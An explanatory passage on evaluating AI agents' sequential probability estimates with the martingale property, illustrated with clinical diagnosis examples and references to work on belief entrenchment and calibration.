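Outcomes may take months to arrive, but an agent's successive probabilities can reveal some errors immediately. If b_t is the probability after t steps and H_t is everything the agent has recorded by then, a well-reasoned probability satisfies

E[b_{t+1} | H_t] = b_t.

An agent's probability today should equal the expected value of its probability tomorrow. If the agent can predict that its estimate will rise, it should already have raised that estimate. Statisticians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

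Suppose an agent estimates a patient's risk of death at 20% and orders a lactate test. It predicts a 30% chance of a high result, which would raise its estimate to 41%, and a 70% chance of a normal result, which would lower it to 11%. The weighted average is 0.3 × 41% + 0.7 × 11% = 20%, which matches its current estimate, so the agent is consistent. If it would instead move to 45% after a high result and stay at 20% after a normal one, the average would be 27.5%, and its current 20% would be too low given its own predictions. An evaluator can ask for all these numbers before anyone runs the test.

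The check can detect more errors when it uses real test results. Suppose an agent gives every patient a 50% chance of a disease that only 10% have, and a test gives the right result for 80% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it. The agent's probability rises to 80% after a positive result and falls to 20% after a negative one. Its numbers are consistent, because the agent's probabilities imply that half of the results will be positive, which would keep the average at 50%. But only 26% of the results are positive, so the average falls to 36%. This predictable fall shows that the starting probability was wrong, even if no diagnoses have been confirmed.

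*Martingale Score* (2025) tests the idea by regressing each change in probability on the probability before it. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to agents that choose which observations to make next.

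Random variation in an agent's stated probabilities produces a negative slope when the change in probability is regressed on the starting value. Suppose a diagnosis is right for 60% of patients, and an agent states 50% or 70% at random on each turn. Its next number will average 60% regardless of its current one, so the slope is −1. If the agent commits to the diagnosis as soon as it states 70%, it will commit for 94% of patients by the fourth turn, each time with a probability 10 points too high. An evaluator can separate this random variation from a real tendency to overreact by asking for each probability twice, then using one answer as the starting value and the other to calculate the change.

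An agent's successive probabilities for a patient must all refer to the same event, such as death within 30 days of admission. "Death within the next 30 days" covers a different period each day. If the agent can also order treatment, its current estimate must already account for the treatment it expects to give.

An agent can pass the check without being calibrated. One that gives every patient a 50% risk of death at every step passes, even if only 10% die. Failing the check shows that the agent is not using its full history correctly, though its probabilities might still match outcomes on average at each step. For example, an agent could give calibrated probabilities on Monday, lose half of the findings overnight, and give less precise but still calibrated probabilities on Tuesday.
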